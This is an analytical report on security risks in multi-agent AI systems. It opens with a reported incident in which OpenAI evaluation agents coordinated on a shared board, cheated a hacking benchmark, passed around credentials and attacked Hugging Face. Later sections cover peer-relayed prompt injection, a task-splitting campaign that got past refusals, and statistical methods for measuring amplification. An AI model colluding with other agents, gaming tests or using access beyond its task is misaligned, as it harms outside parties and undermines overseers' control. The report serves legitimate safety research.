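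OpenAI gave more than a thousand unredacted transcripts to two outside groups, the evaluator METR and the safety research group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents launched in the evaluation had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports their estimate that 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack began took part. They also estimated that 95% of the participants ran on a research-only model, which they call highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

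### Did the group make the agents worse?

Several pieces of evidence suggest that agents that would have given up or stayed within the rules on their own went further because others had. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites one agent that reasoned it should continue the attack because of "peers doing it". TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* reports that the board changed some agents' reasoning and made them more willing to take risks, and that agents assigned each other tasks. OpenAI believes that training models to serve as subagents under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents.

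The Cooperative AI Foundation also cautions that the board may have gathered agents that were already misbehaving, because an agent was unlikely to come across it unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. These agents may have cited their peers to justify what they were already doing. This could also explain why there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

Task difficulty could produce the same pattern. The test was ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, and its designers suspected a few were impossible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), agents spent considerably more time on the board discussing the extremely difficult challenges. An agent with a hopeless task has more reason both to ask for help and to cheat, so use of the board and participation in the attack would be correlated even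 if no agent had influenced another.

The 90% figure can't settle the question because it covers only agents that had found the board and were still active on it. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most about 6% of agents ever used the board, and they were not a random sample. The 95% figure is also incomplete. It suggests that the persistent model was the main cause only if that model ran much less than 95% of the agents in the evaluation.

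A fair comparison would give the same models the same tasks with no way to communicate, and count how many attacked outside systems. A second version could keep the board but remove every mention of the attack, to separate the effect of those messages from the effect of having someone to ask. Transcripts could also help if they showed agents rejecting an attack, reading the board, and then joining in. A transcript of a single agent citing its peers after it had already started would be much weaker evidence.

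Both readings could be partly true. The agents may have found each other because they were already cheating, then gone further than they would have alone. The first message fits that account, since it came from an agent that was stuck and wanted a file, which is much less serious than breaking into another company.

The evidence is clearer that the agents used each other's findings. One agent found publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them, and another later used them. Transcripts also show agents applying exploits that others had suggested. A tip like this can make an already misbehaving agent more capable without changing what it is willing to do. Sharing the credentials gave more agents access to them, but the agent that found them could have used them too, so the sharing doesn't prove that the breach needed more than one agent.

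In Anthropic's comparison, groups of agents and independent agents found similar numbers of software flaws for the same number of tokens, which might suggest that sharing has no benefit. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that real attacks differ from that test because agents working in parallel can do more before defenders respond, and one agent's discovery can prompt another to look for a related weakness. The argument is reasonable, but the July incident had no equal-budget comparison to test it.

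### Unusual conditions and ordinary ones

OpenAI ran both models without the cybersecurity guardrails that a public product would normally have. OpenAI also intentionally disabled monitoring systems during these evaluations, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Most of the attackers ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and they were working on extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks. A rate from this incident, such as 700 attackers among 1,200 users of the board, is almost no evidence of how often agents in a commercial product would do the same.

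Other conditions were ordinary, since companies often run many copies of one model and separate agents often have access to the same internal service. Giving each agent its own sandbox does not isolate them if they can all write to the same place outside it, as the AI Village agents did with their shared folder. In this case, too, clearing the shared store was not enough, because the agents found another way to write to a shared store.

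Engadget's *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board* describes how the agents also accidentally deleted each other's work and suspected some participants of being impostors. Some agents proposed signing their posts with codes, which would have proved only who wrote each post.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that OpenAI's planned remedies include new training environments that teach models to distrust instructions other agents send outside sanctioned channels. This training addresses deference, so it should help most if the group made its members behave worse. It would help less with agents that were already cheating, because an agent can learn to refuse other agents' instructions and still use a password that one of them has posted.

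During cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs, and some used accounts that other agents had created. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which describes the case, considers it less egregious than the OpenAI case. Still, it shows that agents from another developer can find each other through public websites, without a shared internal service.

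In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by the hacking group GTG-1002. The group had Claude break the work into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to other Claude agents. This got past both the models' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. Jones and colleagues had combined a capable model with a less careful one, but GTG-1002 got past these safeguards with agents from a single model family.

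## Estimating amplification from published attack data

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents can't show how much the connections between agents added, because nobody reran them without those connections. Estimates have to come from experiments, most of which report how often an attack worked rather than what connecting the components changed. That effect can often be calculated from the published tables, but the result is sensitive to the method. For example, two versions of the same paper give ratios of 2.0 and 1.06 for the claim that models obey other agents more readily than users.

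### A procedure in six steps

1. State the harm and the unit counted. An agent that agrees to run a program has done less harm than one that runs it, and a share of attempts is a different quantity from a share of models.
2. Choose the baseline. Cutting the link between the reader and the executor, hiding the sender's name and merging the two agents each answer a different question.
3. Match the model, the task and the attacker's effort. Effort includes both the number of tries and the work spent tuning the attack.
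4. Extract paired results. If the same models appear in both conditions, record how each one did in both, because the totals hide which models changed.
5. Calculate the effect on more than one scale.
6. Show the uncertainty, and don't treat many results from one model as if they came from many models.

One study comes close to this standard, though it concerns cheating rather than attacks. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put agents into 420 teams of three and gave each agent a coding task in which one test contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. A fourth teammate, scripted by the researchers, announced that it had cheated, announced that it had reported the faulty test, or stayed silent.

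The baseline is the team with the silent teammate. A team without a fourth member would have been a worse baseline, because any difference could have come from the extra teammate rather than the message. Ozer and colleagues also used the same tasks in every condition and registered their analysis before collecting data.

### One result on three scales

Call the risk in the connected system p1 and the baseline risk p0. The *risk difference* is p1 − p0. The *risk ratio* is p1 ÷ p0, which is the amplification ratio when p0 is the stated baseline. The *odds ratio* compares odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

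[p1 ÷ (1 − p1)] ÷ [p0 ÷ (1 − p0)]

The hypothetical executor obeyed a stranger in 10% of attempts and the reader in 80%. That is a risk difference of 70 percentage points, a risk ratio of 8 and an odds ratio of 36. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when both risks are small, but here it is far larger, so it would be wrong to say the executor was 36 times as likely to obey the reader. An advantage of the odds ratio is that it has no ceiling, whereas a risk ratio can't exceed 2 when the baseline is 50%.

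The cheating experiment looks quite different on each of the three scales. Every column of this table except the last can be calculated from the percentages of agents that cheated.

| Teammate | Cheated | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Odds ratio in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 62.9% | – | – | – | – |
| Admitted cheating | 66.2% | +3 points | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.96 |
| Reported honestly | 55.7% | −7 points | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

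The published odds ratios are further from 1, presumably because they compare agents that run on the same model. In the researchers' earlier work, two of the same seven models never cheated and one always did. If those three behaved the same way here, the other four cheated in about 85% of cases with a silent teammate and 91% with a cheating one, which gives an odds ratio of 1.7.

Both kinds of figure are correct. A cheating teammate raised the cheating rate by 3 points across all the agents and nearly doubled the odds of cheating for agents that could be swayed. A company whose model always cheats on such tasks should expect no effect from the teammate.

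The ratio also depends on which outcome the researchers count. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% called cheating normal after a teammate had called it normal, compared with 3.4% after a teammate had stayed silent. The ratio for this outcome is 4.0, compared with 1.05 for cheating itself in the same experiment.

### Two attacked components

Measuring how two attacks interact takes four rates. Let p00 be the risk when neither component is under attack, p10 and p01 the risks when only the first or only the second is, and p11 the risk when both are. The *additive contrast* is

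p11 − p10 − p01 + p00

This is the number of points the second attack adds when the first is present, minus the number it adds when the first is absent. It is zero if the second attack adds the same amount either way.

The independence baseline gives a slightly different yardstick. If one failure anywhere is enough, the expected risk under both attacks is

1 − (1 − p10)(1 − p01) ÷ (1 − p00)

The division prevents failures that happen without any attack from counting twice. The excess is p11 minus this figure.

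Suppose the system fails in 2% of runs with no attack, 10% with either attack and 30% with both (invented figures).

| Assumption | Expected risk with both attacks | Observed 30% is |
|---|---|---|
| The attacks add | 10% + 10% − 2% = 18% | 12 points higher |
| The attacks are independent | 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 ÷ 0.98 = 17.3% | 12.7 points higher |
| The attacks multiply | 2% × 5 × 5 = 50% | 20 points lower |

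Each attack alone raises the risk fivefold, but together they raise it less than 25-fold, so they weaken each other if we expect the ratios to multiply. The first two rows show that the attacks reinforce each other. These rows are more useful for security decisions because they count the extra failures a company would have to deal with.

The choice hardly matters in the experiment that split a trigger into two fragments. At the highest routing bias, GPT-5-mini produced the marker in 0%, 5%, 3% and 73% of runs, a contrast of 65 points.

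Smaller contrasts take many runs to detect, because the errors in all four rates add to the uncertainty. With 100 runs in each cell of the invented example, the 95% margin of error on the 12-point contrast is about 12.5 points, so the experiment would not reliably show that the attacks interact.

### Obeying a user or a peer

Lupinacci and colleagues used three routes to give 18 models a command to install malware. They counted a model as vulnerable on a route if any of up to 18 attempts succeeded. The table applies the procedure to their main results.

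| Comparison | Vulnerable models | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio (0.5 added to each cell) | Models that changed | Exact paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer agent against user | 18 and 17 of 18 | 5.6 points | 1.06 | 3.2 | 1 | p = 1 |
| Peer agent against document | 18 and 15 of 18 | 16.7 points | 1.20 | 8.4 | 3 | p = 0.25 |

No model resisted the peer, so calculating the plain odds ratio would require dividing by zero. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count. But adding 0.25 instead would raise the first odds ratio from 3.2 to 5.3, so the figure depends more on the correction than on the models.

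The exact paired test, a version of McNemar's test, uses only the models whose result changed. If the route made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. Three changes in the same direction therefore give a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25, and a single change gives 2 × (1/2), or 1.

These p-values don't show that the route is irrelevant. With 17 of 18 models already vulnerable to the user, the highest possible ratio was 1.06, and the 1.20 for documents was also the maximum.

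### What 18 tries hide

Counting an attack as successful if any of 18 tries succeeds shrinks the differences between routes. The next table shows by how much, assuming the tries are independent and using invented pairs of per-try success rates, with the rates in each pair differing by a factor of four.

| Success per try | At least one success in 18 tries | Ratio after 18 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 4% | 17% and 52% | 3.1 |
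| 5% and 20% | 60% and 98% | 1.6 |
| 20% and 80% | 98% and 100% | 1.02 |

In the second row, the risk ratio falls from 4 to 1.6 while the odds ratio rises from 4.75 to 36, so neither ratio is reliable when attempts accumulate.

The logarithm of the chance of resisting every try is proportional to the number of tries, so the ratio of two such logarithms stays the same however many tries are made. For success rates of 5% and 20% per try, the ratio is 4.35 after one try and after 18. It can't be calculated when every model is vulnerable, as with the peer attack, because the chance of resisting is then zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

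A better solution is to use the appendix to the paper by Lupinacci and colleagues, which lists which of the six prompts led each model to install the malware by each route. This gives 108 results per route instead of 18. Some of the ceiling effect remains because the researchers ran each prompt up to three times.

Splitting the results by which of the two manipulative messages the prompt contained turns out to matter a great deal.

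| Prompts | From the user | From a document | From a peer agent | Peer ÷ user | Peer ÷ document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 33 of 54 (61%) | 27 of 54 (50%) | 49 of 54 (91%) | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| Second message | 47 of 54 (87%) | 36 of 54 (67%) | 39 of 54 (72%) | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| Both | 80 of 108 (74%) | 63 of 108 (58%) | 88 of 108 (81%) | 1.10 | 1.40 |

Across all six prompts, attacks succeeded 7 percentage points more often when they came from the peer than when they came from the user. Six models obeyed the peer on more prompts than they obeyed the user, five on fewer, and seven on the same number. Treating the 18 models as a sample gives a 95% interval from −6 to 21 points for this difference, or a ratio of peer to user success between about 0.9 and 1.3. The peer's advantage over the document is clearer, at 23 points with an interval from 4 to 43.

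These intervals are approximate because several models come from the same developer and probably share weaknesses. One combined rate in the paper also implies one more success than the paper's tables show, but this would change any route's rate by at most one percentage point.

The overall ratio of 1.10 averages two opposite effects. With the first message, ten models obeyed the peer on more prompts than they obeyed the user, and one obeyed the peer on fewer. With the second message, two models obeyed the peer on more prompts and ten on fewer. If models simply trusted other agents more than people, changing the message shouldn't reverse the result.

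The wording is a better explanation, since the relaying agent left the manipulative message out. Omitting the first message, which seems to have made models suspicious, helped the attack, while the attack succeeded less often without the second message, which was persuasive.

This doesn't explain why the peer attack worked less often with the second message. The receiving agent presumably saw the same bare commands in both cases, so the drop from 91% to 72% probably came from the relaying agent. The paper doesn't report how often that agent passed the command on.

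### A change of sender is not an interaction test

Splitting the results by message gives a full two-by-two comparison of two routes and two messages. The peer's advantage over the user was 29.6 points with the first message and −14.8 points with the second, so the interaction between route and wording is 44.4 points on the additive scale.

The headline comparison changes the route while the malicious command is always present, so it measures the effect of one factor, not whether attacks on the reader and the executor reinforce each other. Testing that would have required runs with neither agent attacked, each one attacked alone, and both attacked.

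These data are also insufficient to calculate the independence baseline. For a two-step attack, that calculation requires how often the relaying agent passes the command on and how often the receiving agent obeys the same bare command from an unknown sender, and the experiment measured neither. The 1.10 figure compares two complete routes, so it doesn't show how much of the peer route's success comes from the connection.

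### The earlier ratio of 2

An earlier version of the same paper reported vulnerability rates of 41.2% for the user, 52.9% for the document and 82.4% for the peer, among 17 models. Dividing the peer rate by the user rate gives the ratio of 2.0. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a submission to NIST, the US standards agency, repeats all three rates.

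The detailed tables support the counts of 7, 9 and 14 vulnerable models, but the summary table marks LLama3-8b as resistant to the user, while the detailed table marks it as vulnerable. With six vulnerable models instead of seven, the user's rate would be 35.3% and the ratio 2.3. Another passage gives rates of 46.2%, 69.2% and 84.6%, which match 6, 9 and 11 out of 13 and may be left over from a smaller set of models.

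The difference between peer and user is not statistically significant in the current version, but it is in the earlier one. There, eight models obeyed only the peer and one obeyed only the user (p = 0.04, exact paired test).

The change in models doesn't explain the new result. The current version drops LLama3-8b and adds Gemini-2.5-pro and GPT-4.1-mini, but the other 16 models are the same in both versions.

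| Vulnerable among the 16 shared models | User | Document | Peer agent | Peer ÷ user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 6 | 9 | 13 | 2.2 |
| Current version | 15 | 14 | 16 | 1.07 |

The peer's count had little room to rise, while the user's more than doubled. The main reported change in protocol is the number of attack attempts. The earlier version describes one command and one manipulative message, which matches the first message in the current version. The current version uses six prompts and repeats them. The document results fit this account well, since the nine models that failed in the earlier version are exactly the nine shared models that fail in the current version with one particular prompt, which contains that first message.

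The old ratio therefore seems to come from the kind of prompt that most favours the peer route. In the current data, the first message alone still gives a ratio of 1.48.

Extra tries can't easily explain every difference between the two versions. In the earlier version, qwen3:30b resisted the peer, but in the current one it obeyed the peer with all six prompts. A model that compliant should rarely have refused the first time, so either the refusal was due to chance or something else in the set-up changed. The current version is the better source because it reports every prompt, but a single ratio quoted from it would still hide the reversal between messages.

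### How many evaluations have a usable baseline

Recalculations like this need a suitable comparison, and many studies don't include one. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution was to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems.

| Effect studied | Comparison needed | Works with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited or amplified by interaction | The same attack on a single agent | 6 of 21 |
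| No meaningful single-agent version | Keep the agents and vary the relation under study | 12 of 36 |

The groups overlap, since 21 and 36 add up to more than 44. The other 15 works in the first row attacked one multi-agent system or compared several. They can show that an attack works or that one design is weaker than another, but not whether a single agent would have failed just as often. The audit's detailed table lists eight works with a matched single-agent comparison, while the text counts six for this row, and the audit doesn't explain the difference.

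Of the 44 works, 39 compared at least two conditions, such as a system with and without a defence, so the shortage isn't due to a general lack of controls. But these comparisons measure other effects. A defence that halves successful attacks may work equally well on a single agent, so the result doesn't necessarily show anything about interaction.

Thirteen of the works calculated an attack success rate of their own, but they counted different events in different units. Yang and colleagues recommend names that specify the unit, such as per-message or per-run success rate, along with a statement of which event was counted. They also found that 20 works recorded full traces of what the agents did, but only one of those reported an explicit graph showing which events depended on which. A trace may show that an agent read a malicious message and later ran a command, but that doesn't establish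 that the agent ran the command because of the message.

### When two success rates can be compared

Even rates with the same name and unit may not be comparable. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an observed success rate as an estimate of some underlying probability. They consider a comparison sound if comparing the two underlying probabilities makes sense (*conceptual coherence*) and the observed rates measure those probabilities accurately (*measurement validity*).

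Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. A larger trial would estimate both rates more precisely, but neither a larger sample nor confidence intervals can correct the error of comparing the wrong rates.

For attacks, the underlying probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker might have, what resources and information the attacker can use, and how the researchers combine repeated tries. Chouldechova and colleagues demonstrated the last point with 100 harmful prompts and different settings of a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. The average success rate of a single try hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the distribution of success among the prompts changed a lot.

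That distribution determines how much an attacker gains from trying again. Suppose a single try succeeds 20% of the time against each of two systems (an invented figure). In the first system, a fifth of the prompts always work and the rest never do, so 18 tries per prompt still succeed for only 20% of prompts. In the second, every prompt has a 20% chance of working on each try, so at least one of 18 tries succeeds for 98% of prompts. A researcher could therefore report that the systems are equally safe, based on one try per prompt, or that the second is almost five times as vulnerable, based on 18.

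Measurement error can also distort a ratio. Suppose an AI judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successes. True success rates of 2% and 10% would then appear as 6.7% and 13.5%, so a fivefold difference would look twofold. False positives matter most when successful attacks are rare, as they usually are in the baseline.

Lupinacci and colleagues measured success well, by checking whether the malware had actually connected to the attacker rather than relying on a judge's opinion. Their rates are harder to compare across routes, because the attacks had the same goal but differed in wording and in the receiving agent's role.

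### Selected attacks and adaptive attackers

Published attacks tend to be ones that worked. Researchers often try many texts and report the best, and journals and conferences are less likely to accept papers about failed attacks. As a result, published data can show amplification that is only due to chance.

Suppose 20 attack texts all have a true success rate of 30%, and a researcher tests each of them ten times on a connected system. On average, the highest-scoring text will succeed in about 58% of its runs by chance. If the researcher compares this with an ordinary text's 30% on a single agent, the ratio is 1.9 even though connecting the agents changed nothing. Retesting the chosen text in fresh runs on both systems removes this error.

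Comparing an attack's success rates on a connected system and a single agent can be misleading if the attack text was tuned only on the connected system. That text may exploit the connected system's particular weaknesses, and a text tuned on the single agent might have done equally well against the single agent. A fair comparison gives the attacker the same tuning budget for each system and reports the best result for each. The tuned trigger fragments and self-spreading texts in earlier experiments were selected for multi-agent settings, so their success rates show what an attacker can achieve in those settings but not how much the settings contributed.

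Collections of attacks can also lead to underestimates of risk. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition whose organisers built a benchmark from the successful entries, with about seven for each pair of model and scenario. More of them came from the models that were easier to attack. Participants didn't systematically concentrate on those models, so the differences in success rates probably reflect differences in robustness. But someone who reuses the collection on a strong model will mostly be testing texts that worked on weaker ones, and may underestimate what an attacker who targets the strong model could do.

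A real attacker can also learn from failure. In the customer-service system that Li and colleagues tested, an attacker who knew which channels had guards succeeded far more often than one who didn't. A success rate measured with fixed attacks is therefore closer to a lower limit on the risk from a determined attacker.

Adaptation doesn't necessarily raise the amplification ratio, because it also raises the success rate against the single agent. If that rate rises by a larger factor than the multi-agent rate, the ratio falls even though both systems have become less safe. Selective publication probably inflates published ratios overall, but nobody has measured by how much, so any specific correction would be a guess.

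### Bounds instead of a multiplier

Some limits hold without any assumption about how much agents trust each other. Suppose that connecting two agents leaves their individual failure rates unchanged, but that they may share weaknesses. With the reader's 30% and the executor's 10%, the possible range depends on what the attacker needs:

| The attacker needs | Independence baseline | Possible range | Possible ratio |
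|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents to fail | 3% | 0% to 10% | 0 to 3.3 |
| Either agent to fail | 37% | 30% to 40% | 0.8 to 1.1 |

Shared weaknesses can more than triple the risk of the two-step attack but barely affect the risk of the other attack. If a team observes a rate further outside the range than chance would explain, connecting the agents must have changed how at least one of them behaves. The hypothetical system's 24% is an example.

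Once behaviour can change, the only general limit on risk is 100%. The amplification ratio therefore can't exceed 1 divided by the baseline risk, which is about 33 for a baseline of 3% and 5 for a baseline of 20%. This means no single multiplier can apply to every system. For example, a factor of 8 that is correct for a system with a 3% baseline would predict a 160% risk for one with a 20% baseline.

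A baseline of zero still allows a lower bound on amplification. If the executor refused a stranger in all 100 tests, its true rate of obeying strangers is probably below about 3%. An executor that obeys the reader in 80% of attempts is then at least about 27 times as likely to obey the reader as a stranger, ignoring the smaller uncertainty in the 80%. This bound is more informative than an undefined ratio, and it doesn't depend on adding 0.5 to the zero count.

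A defensible summary of the Lupinacci data is that, averaged over these models and prompts, the peer route was 0.9 to 1.3 times as successful as the user route, and that it was more successful than the user route with one message and less successful with the other. This range covers only 18 models from 2025 or earlier and one kind of attack, so it doesn't describe trust between agents in general.

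Combining studies would only widen the range. In the layout experiments, GPT-4o's ratios ran from 0.3 to 4.5 relative to a single agent. In the divided-task experiments, the pairs of models had ratios from 1.2 to 15 relative to the better single-model result. Averaging these ratios would have no clear meaning, because they compare different things. Even used as a crude range, 0.3 to 15 would put the estimate for a 3% baseline anywhere from 0.9% to 45%.

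Companies can learn more from a small test of their own. If hiding the sender's name really cut successful attacks from 24% to 3%, about 40 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop from 6% to 3% with the same reliability would take about 750 runs per condition.

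## Risk models that build a system score from component scores

Testing every combination of agents takes a lot of resources, so several models estimate a system's risk from scores for its parts. Such a model needs a number for how much risk the connections between the parts add. Researchers can measure that number in running systems, derive it from other quantities or choose it by judgment, and how they get it matters more than the rest of the formula. Among five recent models, ATAG has no such number, IE-Prop learns it from recorded runs, and FRIESA-K, KYA and AIVSS use values that their designers chose.

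### Multiplying along an attack path

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL, a tool that draws attack graphs for computer networks. The user enters facts about the system, such as which agents send messages to each other, which model each agent runs on and which attacks work on that model. The tool then uses rules to work out from those facts what an attacker can achieve. As in Spera's model, a rule applies only when the system meets all of the rule's requirements.

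One of the paper's two cases is a trip planner with three agents in a row, all running on GPT-4o-mini. An attacker gets the first agent to pass on a recommendation for a malicious website. The second agent reads hidden instructions there, and the third sends the traveller to a dangerous location. ATAG's graph shows three steps, each requiring the one before, so a designer can see where a single check would stop the attack. But the researchers wrote the rules with this attack in mind, so the example doesn't show that ATAG would find an attack nobody had thought of.

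ATAG scores both agents and paths. It calculates an agent's risk by multiplying its number of connections by the published attack success rate for its model. This uses the number of connections as a proxy for the damage an attacker could do, which can mislead. In an invented example, an agent with ten connections and a 20% success rate scores 2.0, while an agent that can make payments but has one connection and an 80% success rate scores 0.8.

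ATAG scores a path by multiplying the success rates of its steps. The rates come from a database of 44 records on 37 model versions, which the researchers compiled from three papers and their own attacks. Apart from the usual limits of published success rates, the product is close to the independence baseline, because most papers on such attacks test a model by itself. The product is correct only if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next.

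Suppose that every agent obeys a stranger's instruction in 20% of attempts but obeys a compromised agent in 60%.

| Agents on the path | Stand-alone rates multiplied | Actual risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2² = 4% | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% | 3 |
| 3 | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 0.2 × 0.6² = 7.2% | 9 |
| 5 | 0.2⁵ = 0.03% | 0.2 × 0.6⁴ = 2.6% | 81 |

ATAG's scores are meant to rank paths, and the error distorts that ranking because it triples with each extra agent. A two-agent path with a 10% rate at each step and no interaction has a risk of 1%. ATAG would rank it as riskier than the five-agent path, although the five-agent path is more than twice as dangerous. Multiplying can also overstate risk, for instance when agents ignore the malicious part of a peer's message, as they did in one test by Lupinacci and colleagues.

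Another problem is that the published rules count the same success rate repeatedly in the paper's second case, a system that answers email. The attack starts with an injection into the orchestrator, and several later steps depend on it. The injection only has to succeed once, but its success rate enters the final product four times. At a rate of 50%, this alone would cut the calculated risk to an eighth of what it should be.

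Gandhi and colleagues report no computed scores for either case, so nobody can compare scores with observed attacks. Both errors look fixable. ATAG could count each event once. It already records every connection, so it could also store a success rate for each connection as well as for each model, although someone would still have to measure those rates.

### Learning the interaction from recorded runs

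*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of each message from data. Its method, IE-Prop (October 2026), uses a finished run to predict whether each agent gave a wrong answer. It predicts ordinary errors, not deliberate attacks.

The method works in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. A value of 0 means a 50% risk, and negative values mean lower risks. For each agent, IE-Prop does three things:

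1. A small neural network turns a sign of the agent's own uncertainty, such as its stated confidence, into a local error score.
2. For each incoming message, a second network uses the task and both agents' roles and outputs to produce two adjustments, one for a sender that was right and one for a sender that was wrong.
3. Nobody has told the method whether the sender was right, so it averages the two adjustments, weighted by the sender's estimated risk, and adds the result to the local score.

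Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent has a local score of −1.1, which is a 25% risk. It receives one message, which adjusts the score by −0.9 if the sender was right and by +2.0 if the sender was wrong.

| Sender's estimated risk | Averaged adjustment | Receiver's log-odds | Receiver's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.1 × 2.0 = −0.61 | −1.71 | 15% |
| 40% | 0.6 × (−0.9) + 0.4 × 2.0 = 0.26 | −0.84 | 30% |
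| 80% | 0.2 × (−0.9) + 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.42 | 0.32 | 58% |

The calculation starts with the agents that receive no messages and follows the graph from there. The receiver's 30% becomes the sender's risk for the next agent, so an early mistake can affect the estimate for the last one.

The adjustment for a wrong sender can be negative, for instance when the receiver's reply shows that it caught the mistake. In an earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, a message the receiver rejects can be given less weight, but a riskier sender can never lower the receiver's estimated risk.

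Averaging in log-odds is an approximation. In the 40% row, the receiver's risk is 12% if the sender was right and 71% if it was wrong. The weighted average of those two risks is 36%, but averaging in log-odds gives 30%. An exact calculation would have to include every combination of right and wrong senders, or 1,024 for an agent with ten senders.

### How well the learned estimates work

Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on teams of four agents that answered school maths problems, medical exam questions and questions based on web pages. The teams ran on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. In one layout, each agent received only the previous agent's output. In another, each received all earlier outputs, and in the third, a summariser combined the answers of independent specialists.

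AUROC measures accuracy as the chance that the method assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The main baseline was a predictor that saw the receiver's role, task and output but none of the incoming messages. On the maths and medical questions, IE-Prop beat this baseline in 46 of 54 comparisons, by about 0.05 on average. The exchange between agents therefore contains information about risk that the receiver's output alone does not. Carrying risk forward through several agents also helped, raising the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655 in the sequential layout.

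The scores varied from 0.49 to 0.89. For medical questions on the smallest model, they stayed between 0.49 and 0.53 in every layout, about as good as guessing. IE-Prop also beat PropUQ-MAS, which needs no training, in 42 of 54 comparisons, but in only nine of 18 with the largest model. When the researchers trained IE-Prop on two sets of questions and tested it on the third, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in seven of nine comparisons.

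IE-Prop's interaction term is learned from data, but its meaning is unclear. To check it, the researchers gave the trained method correct labels for whether each sender was right or wrong, then reversed them. If the two adjustments meant what they are supposed to mean, reversing the labels would make the predictions worse. With specialists and a summariser, it made them better on average. Extra training brought the adjustments into line with the labels but barely changed prediction accuracy. The adjustments don't measure how much a wrong sender harms a receiver, and the paper describes them as associations rather than causes.

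Using the method for security would raise further problems. It needs the receiver's output, so it can't score a command before the executor has responded to it. AUROC measures only ranking, so a high AUROC doesn't show that answers with an estimated risk of 30% are wrong 30% of the time. Attackers write messages that are meant to look correct, and the training runs contained none. Researchers could train a similar model on recorded attacks, labeled to show which agents were compromised, but its estimates might be wrong if attackers changed tactics.

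### A derived control term and a chosen amplification term

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a formula called FRIESA-K:

risk = frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification ÷ control effectiveness

The last term, control effectiveness, comes from a Markov model in which a system moves at random between states such as safe, compromised, contained and catastrophic. It is the probability of catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them. In one example, controls on a warehouse robot reduce the probability of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds from about 77% to 51%, so their effectiveness is 1.53. The derivation is sound, but the result depends on the rates at which the system moves between states, and the example uses default rates rather than measured ones.

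Amplification, which represents how a failure broadens along its path, is a default value, 1.65 for the robot and 1.25 for a banking agent. The robot's risk score is 2,563,283 and the banking agent's is 966,412, a ratio of 2.65. Severity times amplification is 2.64 times as high for the robot, and the remaining terms nearly cancel out. The comparison therefore mostly reproduces the values the researchers put in.

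Karim and colleagues say that the scores are comparative and not calibrated to monetary or physical losses. They also say that their theorem about single failure paths doesn't yet cover multi-agent settings, where controls can overlap. These limits make seven-digit scores hard to justify.

### Multipliers chosen by judgment

Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, describes open-source software for governing agents, whose name stands for "Know Your Agents". It adds up points for an agent's traits, such as the number of tools that can change data and the sensitivity of the data it handles. It then multiplies the total if the agent has certain risky combinations of traits. The multipliers include:

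- 1.5 for an agent that runs code and takes input from users
- 1.4 for an agent that handles classified data without human oversight
- 1.2 for an agent from a marketplace that delegates to at least three others.

If several multipliers apply, KYA multiplies them together, up to a limit of 2, and caps the final score at 100. Most of the multipliers concern one agent's traits rather than links between agents. KYA accounts for links by adding as many as 25 points to the score of an agent that delegates to risky agents. It also lowers an orchestrator's separate trust score when an agent working for it misbehaves, by three points for each attempt to use a forbidden tool. The software detects the misbehaviour, but Quadri chose how many points to deduct for it.

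KYA rejects any multiplier below 1, so its multipliers can't represent a combination that makes a system safer. Hagag and colleagues found such a combination in their experiments, where giving GPT-4o an orchestrator and a single executor halved the share of harmful browser tasks it completed.

Quadri scored six agents with and without the multipliers, and two of them moved to a higher risk category. One went from 57 to 68, past the threshold of 60 for high risk, and any multiplier above about 1.05 would have had the same effect. The other went from 63 to 94 with a multiplier of 1.5, past the threshold of 85 for critical risk. A multiplier of 1.3 would have left it in the high category, so the second result depends on an untested multiplier. Quadri acknowledges that the weights come from expert judgment and that no one has calibrated them against real incidents.

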